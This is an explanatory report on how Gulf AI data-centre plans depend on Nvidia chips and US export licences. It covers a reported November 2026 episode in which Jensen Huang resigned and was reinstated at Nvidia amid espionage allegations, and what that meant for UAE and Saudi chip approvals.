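# The Nvidia scandal of November 2026 and the Gulf's AI investments

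## How Gulf AI plans came to depend on Nvidia chips and US permission

Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. Between those dates, Hancock (2026) asked in the Fortune magazine article *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* whether trouble at Nvidia could disrupt the economic plans of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

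Both states are building large data centres around Nvidia's chips and need the US government's permission for each chip they import, neither of which was true four years earlier.

### Chips, compute and licences

An AI chip, or GPU (graphics processing unit, a name left over from video-game hardware), does many simple calculations at the same time. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, and running the finished model for users takes the same sort of arithmetic. Both jobs need thousands of these chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The A100 is now old, and the industry came to measure computing capacity in units of its successor, the H100. US officials eventually authorised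 the GB300, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, for the Gulf.

Compute is the calculating capacity that such chips supply. A company can own compute or rent it remotely, so a chip that stays in Abu Dhabi can do work for a customer in Singapore or Shanghai. Engineers measure the size of data centres by the electricity they draw, because power and cooling limit how many chips a site can hold. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The campus that the UAE and the United States announced in 2025 is planned to reach 5 GW.

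An export licence is the US government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and handles the applications. Since October 2023 it has sorted AI chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The strictest controls on data-centre chips start at a TPP of 4,800.

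The requirement also applies to chips bought through a middleman. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, but BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips produced with American software, technology or factory equipment, and over their resale between foreign countries.

### Why the two states chose AI

Both governments still rely on oil and gas to fund much of what they do, and both want income that will outlast these fuels. AI suits the resources they already have. ORF America's *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* attributes the region's 2025 chip deals to its energy, land and investment capital. CSIS observed that data-centre companies in general gravitate to places with cheap power, few obstacles to building and generous incentives. A Gulf state that hosts data centres is, in effect, selling its energy in another form, potentially to customers who don't buy oil.

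The UAE appointed the world's first minister for artificial intelligence in 2017, adopted a national AI strategy the same year, and founded an AI university in 2019. Its location is also a selling point. Officials said in the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the country, close enough for an AI service to respond without much delay. In November 2024, Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley wrote in the Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had both made AI central to their national development strategies.

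Neither state had chips. Nvidia met that need while marketing the idea of "sovereign AI", which holds that a country should own the computing capacity on which its government and companies run AI, and should build models from its own data and in its own language, rather than rent everything from abroad. In February 2024, Huang told the World Government Summit in Dubai that every country needs to produce its own intelligence. Governments were a welcome new class of customer for Nvidia, alongside the handful of American cloud companies that bought most of its output. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Hancock that Huang was "the public face of Nvidia's sovereign AI pitch" and had his own ties to Gulf leaders.

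A government that buys sovereign AI from Nvidia gains control over its data and perhaps its models, but not over the hardware, which one foreign company supplies under the export law of one foreign state.

### From controls on China to controls on the Gulf

The first US controls on AI chips concerned China. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for selling advanced chips, and computers containing them, to Chinese buyers. Buyers in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi could still order them freely. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), first gave the military reasons that China used such chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military planning. It also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens.

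That left the problem of diversion, which means sending controlled items to unauthorised buyers or countries. Chinese companies could not order H100s directly, but someone in a third country could order them and pass them on. In mid-2023 US officials told Nvidia that some A100 and H100 sales to "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East" would need licences. The officials did not publish a rule. Nvidia disclosed the change in a quarterly filing that August but, according to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips*, did not identify the countries.

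The public rule followed on 17 October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to most countries in the bureau's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 covers countries that raise missile-technology concerns and has included most Gulf states, so Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both US partners, came under the same rule as US adversaries. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors on the same day, listed Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam among the countries affected and noted that Israel was exempt.

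On paper, the terms for the Gulf were mild. BIS would review most applications for D:4 countries with a presumption of approval, so officials needed a reason to refuse. They would presume denial for China and for any buyer anywhere whose parent company was headquartered there. The rule therefore left the Gulf market open but gave Washington a say over each large order.

The US government could also restrict chip exports at short notice. New controls were due to begin on 17 November 2023, but Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported that on 23 October the government told Nvidia they already applied to its most powerful data-centre products, including the A100 and H100. A few days earlier, Nvidia had warned investors that it could not be sure of getting licences for its customers, or timely decisions.

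Nvidia expected this to have no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong. Nvidia (2023) later reported data-centre revenue of $14.51 billion for the quarter that ended on 29 October, up 279% on the year before. A Gulf buyer who lost a place in the queue had a serious problem, while Nvidia could sell the chips to another customer.

### G42 gives up its Chinese suppliers

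Once chips needed US export licences, buyers with Chinese connections risked losing their supply. G42, the Abu Dhabi-backed AI firm that now leads the UAE's main computing project, had the most to lose of any Gulf company. It had used Chinese equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the US and China. Early in 2024 the company said its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings.

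The reward came that April, when Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board. The investment was private, but ORF America credits the Biden administration with brokering the partnership. In May 2024 the two companies announced a further $1 billion project in Kenya, with a data centre, cloud services and research on AI in local languages. Dent and Rumley saw both the promise and the danger of such partnerships in the Kenyan project. In their view, American officials had to protect the technology without restricting it so tightly that Gulf states turned to America's adversaries for it.

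Dropping its Chinese suppliers made G42 easier for BIS to trust, but it also left the company with fewer alternatives if BIS refused permission.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case decisions on chip exports with numerical rules. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but eased that requirement for some countries more than others. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the aim as making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

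Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, and countries under an arms embargo could expect refusal. Saudi Arabia and the UAE fell in the middle tier with everyone else, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the government set a quota of 790 million TPP for each country in this tier. Officials would presume approval until a country had used up its quota and refuse applications after that. The quota had to last through 2027 and equaled about 50,000 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each.

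A government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with those of the US. A company could also apply to become a "national validated end user", which would give it its own allowance in addition to the country's. CSIS converted most of these limits into GB300s, the chips Gulf buyers wanted.

| Route for a Gulf buyer | Ceiling in H100s | Same performance in GB300s |
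|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 1,700 | about 450 |
| Country quota through 2027 | 50,000 | about 13,200 |
| Country quota doubled by a government agreement | 100,000 | about 26,400 |
| One validated national company, by the end of 2027 | 320,000 | about 84,400 |

CSIS treats the last column as a shrinking cap, which is slightly misleading because 13,200 GB300s can do as much as 50,000 H100s. The total computing power allowed under the quota would have stayed fixed while the performance of AI hardware doubled about every 1.9 years, leaving the middle tier further and further behind the leaders. CSIS understood the rule's purpose as keeping that tier at least a generation behind.

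It is unclear whether the rule would have left the two Gulf states worse off, although its end was later celebrated. They had needed a licence for every controlled chip since 2023, so being allowed to place small orders without one was an improvement. CSIS thought the UAE in particular would welcome the clarity. The UAE already had a memorandum of understanding with Washington and the Microsoft partnership, and G42 was a natural candidate for validated status. But that status was hard to get, because four US departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) had to agree and the applicant had to show that it was cutting China out of its supply chain.

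The rule was still bad news for a country with very large plans, especially for capacity that no American cloud giant was going to use. Those companies, the "hyperscalers", had a separate allowance that let an approved American firm put up to 7% of its total AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A Gulf state could host a good deal of American computing power, but would have found it much harder to build the same amount for itself. CSIS expected rich middle-tier governments to resent depending on Washington's goodwill for their AI ambitions, and to start looking for ways to reduce that dependence.

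### The bargain of May 2025

Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but they never had to. On 13 May, as President Trump began a tour of the Gulf, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the new administration was dropping it. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff to ignore the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the rule from its regulations only on 19 November 2026, and until then companies were unsure which parts still applied.

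Licensing continued after the quotas ended. G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, had to wait until November 2025 for Commerce to authorise their GB300s. On the day BIS abandoned the rule, it also warned industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, naming Huawei's Ascend line. The warning made the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia less attractive to anyone who hoped for American licences.

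Agreements between governments replaced a published formula. On 15 May, the day companies would have had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus under a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) says that the United States will facilitate "deeper technology cooperation", starting with a 1 GW data centre that must meet American security standards, and that both governments will make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in America. A joint working group was to start within 30 days and monitor progress.

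The UAE made the larger commitments. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), it must build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those it gets at home. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to guard against diversion. These commitments supported a wider Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

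The two governments also reserved the compute for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would run the data centres and sell "American-managed cloud services throughout the region". This differs greatly from the sovereign AI that Huang had described in Dubai, because American firms control the data centres even though the UAE supplies the site, the power and a large share of the money. Emirati leaders evidently thought the trade was worth making, since they could have counted on so few chips under the Diffusion Rule.

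Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by the Arab Times, that the deal could let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If all of those were GB300s, one year's imports would be about 38 times the quota that the Diffusion Rule had set for the whole period to the end of 2027. But the figure was preliminary, and the announcements from the White House, the Commerce Department and the Emirati foreign ministry do not give a number of chips. After Trump's visit, the UAE had a political commitment but not yet the licences.

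The Saudi stop on the same tour brought a sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Humain and, according to ORF America, a $10 billion collaboration between Humain and Nvidia's American competitor AMD. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a research centre in Washington, told Hancock that Nvidia's deals with G42 and Humain both "sit on government-to-government agreements".

### A supplier and a licensing government

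The two states therefore depend separately on Nvidia and the US government. Nvidia decides what it builds, which customers it supplies first when chips run short, and how much attention its leaders give the Gulf. The government decides whether each shipment may leave the country and on what conditions. It revised its policy on Gulf chip purchases four times between the summer of 2023 and May 2025, once by private notice to Nvidia and once by telling its staff to ignore a rule two days before companies would have had to comply with it.

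The Gulf's plans depend on both Nvidia's supply and US permission, and either can fail without the other. In October 2023 Nvidia was willing to sell, but the US government restricted exports with immediate effect. A licence, in turn, allows Nvidia to ship chips but does not require it to. A scandal around Nvidia's chief executive directly affects the company. It affects the licences only if officials or members of Congress treat the suspicion of Chinese espionage as a reason to tighten export controls, and Hancock judged this to be the more immediate worry for Gulf governments.

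## Jensen Huang's resignation and return at Nvidia

In early November 2026 American newspapers, including the New York Times on 6 November, reported that US intelligence agencies believed Jensen Huang had been involved with a woman who worked for Chinese intelligence. The woman was Alice Huang, who is not related to him. *The downfall of Jensen Huang, AI's $5.7 trillion man* (Kahn, 2026) described her as a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Media reports have also raised the possibility that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The story therefore involved an Nvidia customer as well as Jensen Huang's private life, which helps to explain why Congress took it up so quickly.

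### From the first reports to the resignation

Within a week Huang had sent a memo to Nvidia's 42,000 employees in which he admitted that he had been "unfaithful" to his wife and apologised. The board set up a committee of independent directors to investigate, and the committee hired its own lawyers. Congressional leaders summoned Huang to answer questions, and federal agencies said they were looking into the matter.

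Huang was still chief executive on 11 November, when the New York Times reported allegations of a second affair, this one with an Nvidia executive who reported directly to him. He had resigned by the next morning, after 33 years in the job. Nvidia announced the resignation on 12 November, but its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, dates his departure to 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

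Nvidia gave no reason for Huang's departure in its announcement or, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) noted, in the SEC filing. The timing suggests that the second report prompted his departure, since he had survived five days of the espionage story and was gone within a day of the other one, but the board may already have been losing patience. A few days later, Arab News' *Musk, tech leaders back Jensen Huang* (2026) carried a report that he had misled senior Nvidia executives about Alice Huang by describing the relationship as a business one. If so, the directors had a third reason to want him out, because they couldn't rely on what he told his own colleagues.

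### The fall in the share price

Nvidia's shares fell about 13% in early trading on 12 November, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put the company's loss of market value that week at about $800 billion. According to Talk Fuse's *Nvidia shares recover from 14% fall after Jensen Huang quits* (2026), the shares fell as much as 14% on 12 November but closed down only 4.34%, which left Nvidia worth more than $4 trillion. Over the five trading days to 13 November, the first full week after the New York Times report, the shares lost 12.75%.

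The $800 billion figure therefore comes from near the low point of a morning sell-off, and the loss was smaller by the end of the week. Not all of it can be attributed to Huang. The shares had already dropped from their October record, and Kahn listed other concerns among AI investors at the time: rising interest rates, warnings that the technology could cause human extinction, and American voters' hostility to data centres in the midterm elections. But the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both rose in the week that Nvidia fell, so most of that week's loss was probably specific to Nvidia.

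Few people expected Nvidia to stop shipping chips. Kahn noted that its products remained the industry standard and that it had sold its entire supply through the following year. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, told Kahn that the danger was longer-term. Without Huang's willingness to make large bets and persist when some failed, he said, Nvidia could become "just another chip company".

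### Eleven days without Huang

The campaign to bring him back began almost immediately. By 16 November, more than 158,000 people had signed an open letter urging the board to reinstate him, including Tesla head Elon Musk and Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick.

The board did not at first intend to bring Huang back. Harvey Jones, the chair, said so on 17 November, on a call with analysts about Nvidia's first quarterly results since Huang's departure. The results beat Wall Street's expectations, according to Fortune, but Nvidia's shares then fell sharply that week and pulled other AI companies' shares down with them, as Nolan (2026) recalled in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Some investors feared for the many AI companies that depended on Nvidia's money as well as its chips. By Friday 20 November, Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, was writing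 that everyone in technology except the board thought the board had made a huge mistake.

The Trump administration had meanwhile shown no wish to quarrel with Beijing over the affair. On 13 November, US officials said they did not expect Trump to raise the case with Xi Jinping at their upcoming summit in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump not expected to raise Alice Huang case with China's Xi* (2026). On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Jensen Huang and that doing so would be "the best thing for the Company" and for the country.

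Huang told senators on 3 December that Trump had phoned him twice during his absence. He also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to Nvidia's board to give assurances about Huang's return (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

The board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, six days after Jones ruled it out. Jones stayed on as chair, and Kress went back to being only chief financial officer. Trump said he had "convinced" the board.

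Nvidia's shares were up 29% just before the market opened and about 34% by midday, and the S&P 500 rose 5%. A gain of 14.6% is enough to reverse a fall of 12.75%, so the jump more than recovered the first week's losses, though not necessarily the second week's. The rise can't be attributed to Huang alone. Trump's post had appeared on a Sunday, when the market was shut, so on Monday morning investors were reacting both to Huang's return and to the fact that the president, who controls Nvidia's export licences, had publicly committed himself to the company's success.

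### The board's reasons

Nvidia said the decision was unanimous and gave two main reasons for it. The directors had held a series of discussions with Huang and were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". They had also received input from "senior levels of the United States government" that made them confident his return posed no national security risk. Jones added that Huang's return was in the interests of shareholders, employees, partners and customers.

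A board doesn't usually vouch for a chief executive's honesty unless someone has questioned it, so the mention of candour fits the report that he had misled his colleagues about Alice Huang. Nvidia did not disclose what he told the directors, or what they learned between 17 and 23 November.

The security argument is weaker than it sounds. A board can't assess a foreign intelligence operation by itself, so it was reasonable to ask the government. But the reassurance came from an administration whose president was openly campaigning for Huang's return and whose vice president had offered officials for this purpose. The officials may well have been right, but their opinion was not independent, and Nvidia published none of the reasoning behind it.

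The directors also acted before their own investigation was finished. Nvidia said the independent committee would finish it with Huang's cooperation. The company also announced a second committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and national security risks, and a search for a chief compliance officer. The new officer will report to a board committee rather than to Huang, so Huang will not be able to simply overrule the officer.

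Dan Ives, a financial analyst who has long been enthusiastic about technology shares, had a simpler explanation. He told Nolan that the board "knew it had no choice". That is easy to believe after a week of falling prices and a presidential appeal.

### What is known about Alice Huang

On 1 December, Huang gave a closed-door interview under oath to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It lasted nearly 12 hours, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). He testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, and the House committees released a transcript of his interview the next day.

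Huang confirmed to the House committees that he had been in "sporadic" communication with Alice Huang from late 2023 until a few months before the interview, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also testified that he had met her in Beijing in May 2026 during a trip with Trump, as Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026) reported from the transcript. A Reuters photographer had photographed them embracing in June 2024, after Huang's speech at Computex, a large technology fair in Taipei. At the Senate hearing, Huang said she had asked for a meeting with Nvidia to discuss "things she's interested in", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang testimony live updates* (2026). Whatever its purpose, that request brought the relationship into the company's business.

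The allegation that she worked for Chinese intelligence is based on press reports of what US agencies believed, and the House committees' summaries of the testimony add no evidence for it. Nvidia refers to "recent reporting" that Huang was the target of a foreign intelligence effort, but does not confirm that the reporting is correct.

Huang denies knowing of any such effort or helping it. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate committee, he said he did not believe during their contacts that she was a spy or an intelligence asset. He also said he had never received a defensive briefing about her, which is a warning US agencies can give to someone foreign spies may be targeting. The government should be able to check that claim fairly easily. If it is true, agencies that suspected her face an awkward question about why they did not warn the head of the country's most important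 chip company.

His denial that he gave her secrets changed slightly between the two sessions. JC Post's *Read the statement* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks for the House as saying that he did not believe he had ever provided sensitive or confidential information to her. Two days later he told the senators that he "never provided" any. The difference may be just a matter of drafting, but only the first version leaves room for a disclosure he had forgotten or hadn't noticed.

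#### The phone and the computer

Huang could also have exposed information without handing anything over, because Alice Huang may have been able to use his devices. The committee's 1 December release stated that at least once in China she "had unmonitored access" to devices including a smartphone and a PC, and that these held sensitive business information that Nvidia had not made public. Three days later the committee published the transcript with an index of highlights in House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The index states that she "could have had access" to his devices in China. Arab News returned to the stronger version, reporting that Huang had confirmed her access.

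The weaker claim means that the devices were within her reach while nobody was watching. The stronger one could mean the same thing, or that she picked them up. Neither is evidence that she opened a file or copied anything, but Huang's denial that he gave her information does not rule it out. Examining the devices might settle the matter, if investigators can obtain them and the traces have not been erased over time.

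#### What Huang could not remember

In his House interview, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the committee's count. Newsday's *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) put the total at more than 200. These counts are a little unfair, since a witness under oath for nearly 12 hours has good reason to be cautious, and his lawyers will have told him so. Some of the gaps are still hard to believe. Huang said he did not recall whether he currently held a US security clearance, although he said he had held one at various times. He also did not recall whether he had told the government about his affairs, which the committee maintains the terms of a clearance required him to do.

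The two committee chairmen, the Republicans Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) also lists testimony that he had no knowledge of China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service. The chairmen want Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year, so they had a motive to pick out the most damaging passages. But Huang partly conceded the point in the Senate, saying that he had concentrated on engineering and building the business, and until recently "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

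He also changed his position on smuggling. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but on 3 December he told the senators that, regretfully, he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them.

According to the House committee's index, Huang routinely deletes his messages. Because his recollection is also poor, investigators will have to rely heavily on other people's records to find out what passed between him and Alice Huang. This also explains why Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate committee, demanded in his opening statement that Nvidia preserve every document relating to the affair (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

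### The inquiries still open on 6 December

When Nvidia reinstated Huang, Trump said that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law and did not regard his return as a national security risk. Orton (2026) noted in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of whether it had complied with export controls.

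Trump's statement was narrower than an acquittal. Federal agencies had said less than two weeks earlier that they were investigating, so he was describing what the government had found so far. His statement would be true even if the original newspaper reports were entirely accurate and Huang had been an unwitting target, because a person does not break the law merely by being deceived by a foreign intelligence service.

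Several bodies were still at work on 6 December.

| Who is investigating | Subject | Position on 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of Nvidia's independent directors | The reported intelligence effort aimed at Huang | Continuing despite his return |
| Federal agencies | The reports about Huang and Alice Huang | No result announced |
| SEC | Whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors | Civil inquiry, first reported by the Wall Street Journal |
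| The two House committees | Security risks of Nvidia's chip sales; Huang's relationship with Alice Huang | Transcript released; the chairmen promise to go on |
| Senate Banking Committee | Chip smuggling, export controls and Huang's conduct | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick due on 17 December |

The Senate inquiry could matter most to Gulf buyers, because it reaches beyond Nvidia to the department that issues their licences. It is becoming an examination of the Trump administration's whole approach to chip exports. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily, and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, also wants to subpoena members of Nvidia's board. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that", rather than whom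 he had slept with.

### Why Huang mattered to the Gulf

Huang's resignation worried foreign governments more than the departure of a large supplier's chief executive usually would, because so much of Nvidia's business with states depended on politics and he handled the politics himself.

Huang had unusual access to Trump. Fortune (2025) reported that he met the president in December 2025 to discuss export controls on Nvidia's chips. During the same visit to Washington, lawmakers left out of the annual defence bill a provision that would have given American buyers priority over those in China and other embargoed countries. Taipei Times (2025) called this a major lobbying win for Nvidia. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reported that he travelled to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, and that around that time the US government approved licences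 for some Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a more advanced version of the H100. Trump and Lutnick have the most say over whether a Gulf state gets its chips, and Huang told the House committees that they were his main contacts in the administration.

A Gulf government could therefore regard him as an advocate in Washington with his own reasons to want the sale approved. His stated principles only partly favour Gulf buyers, though. He told the senators that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, which supports selling to Riyadh and Abu Dhabi. He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Together, these principles suggest that Gulf buyers can expect to receive chips, but that American buyers will have priority.

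Huang also controlled a great deal of money. According to Kahn, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in the companies that build leading AI models by the end of July 2026, and about twice that across the whole AI industry. It had pledged a further $170 billion in guarantees and similar commitments to help AI companies and data-centre operators borrow. Such companies are the natural tenants for a large data centre in the Gulf, so Nvidia could have hurt the region's plans by becoming more cautious with its money, even if it delivered every chip on time.

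Huang also had relationships with Gulf leaders, to whom he had been selling sovereign AI in person since at least his Dubai speech of February 2024. Two prominent investors from the region defended him before Nvidia announced his departure. Hussain Sajwani, founder of the Dubai property company Damac, and the Saudi investor Prince Khaled bin Alwaleed said that losing him would be a mistake, according to The National's *Gulf business leaders rally behind Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026).

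Their support is good evidence of Huang's standing among Gulf businesspeople, but both men were speaking as investors, not for their governments. The official purchases rest on agreements between states, and the rulers who made them can call Trump without Huang's help. Huang's absence could have deprived them of a useful ally in Washington, but it did not lead to any licence being cancelled. The US government's main change to chip policy during the eleven days he was gone was a rule on remote access to computing power, aimed at Chinese companies.

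## The US licences for chips sent to the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In November 2025 the US government authorised both G42 and Humain, the two main Gulf buyers of Nvidia's chips, to buy a limited quantity. When Huang resigned, G42 had been able to import AI chips without a licence since July 2026, but Humain still needed one.

### How a licence works

The exporter usually applies for the licence. It can be Nvidia, a company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, or an American cloud company stocking its own data centre abroad. The departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application alongside BIS. A single licence can cover thousands of chips, so there are few applications. In July 2026 BIS eased its rules for the UAE, covering military and industrial goods as well as chips. It estimated that the change would spare exporters only about 50 applications a year and $950 in paperwork,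 according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

The licence form takes about half an hour to fill in, but meeting the conditions takes much longer. Earlier authorisations for UAE companies required physical security, cybersecurity and measures to prevent diversion, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Guards and locked halls make it harder to carry chips out of a building, and cybersecurity makes it harder for outsiders to use them remotely. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities to watch for diversion.

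Microsoft went through this process before any Emirati company did. Licences from the Biden administration let it install the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of GB300s and with stricter safeguards. Microsoft credited its success largely to its work on the security conditions.

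The A100 is an old chip, so these numbers represent far fewer chips of a newer model such as the GB300. The A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, while the GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, based on the 15,000 trillion four-bit operations a second listed in *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a data sheet from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. On that measure, the licence for 60,400 A100 equivalents covers about 5,000 GB300s. Comparing the chips on 16-bit arithmetic, where the GB300's lead is smaller, gives about 7,500.

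Microsoft was also laying the groundwork for its Emirati partner, G42, to get American chips. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who sits on G42's board, called the September licences a "first step" towards Emirati access, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE* reported that he expected direct access to the best American chips to be "part of G42's future". G42 got that access within weeks.

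### The authorisations of 19 November 2025

The US Commerce Department announced the approvals for G42 and Humain together, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies were receiving approvals to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)".

The limit of 35,000 chips probably applied to each company separately, although that sentence omits the word "each" and could be read as giving a shared total. Commerce wrote of "approvals" in the plural, and Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported from the department's emailed statement that the limit was 35,000 for each company. The two approvals therefore come to 70,000 chips. The word "equivalent" suggests that Commerce was limiting computing power rather than the number of chips, although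 the statement gives no method for converting between models.

The licences were generous by the standards of the abandoned Diffusion Rule. G42 alone could now buy more chips than the rule would have allowed the whole UAE, even if an agreement with Washington had doubled the country's quota. But the licences were a small start compared with Gulf ambitions, since Humain had said earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

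Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not list, and promised that BIS would monitor compliance. It said that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about the requirements, which suggests that officials were still working out at least some of the details when they made the announcement.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute called the sale a core part of the Trump administration's "Compute Diplomacy", in which access to chips helps to bind partners to the United States (*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, 2026). This helps explain the joint announcement and its timing. It also means that a licence depends on the buyer's political relationship with the United States as well as on its security.

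### How much electricity 35,000 chips need

Data-centre plans are measured in megawatts (MW) and licences in chips, so comparing them requires a conversion. The standard GB300 rack holds 72 chips. Lenovo rates its version of the rack at 135 kilowatts (kW), with peaks of up to 155 kW. In normal heavy use, that is about 1.9 kW per chip, including the rack's other processors and networking equipment. An order of 35,000 chips fills about 486 racks, which draw about 66 MW at 135 kW each.

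SemiAnalysis estimates that the chip alone uses 1.4 kW, or 2.12 kW with its share of the surrounding equipment and cooling. In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 MW of new capacity for about 27,000 chips, which works out at 3.1 kW each, well above both of SemiAnalysis's figures.

| Basis of the estimate | Power per chip | Power for 35,000 chips | Share of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo's rack, normal rating | 1.9 kW | 66 MW | 6.6% |
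| Lenovo's rack, peak | 2.2 kW | 75 MW | 7.5% |
| SemiAnalysis, with cooling | 2.1 kW | 74 MW | 7.4% |
| Humain's plan | 3.1 kW | 109 MW | 10.9% |

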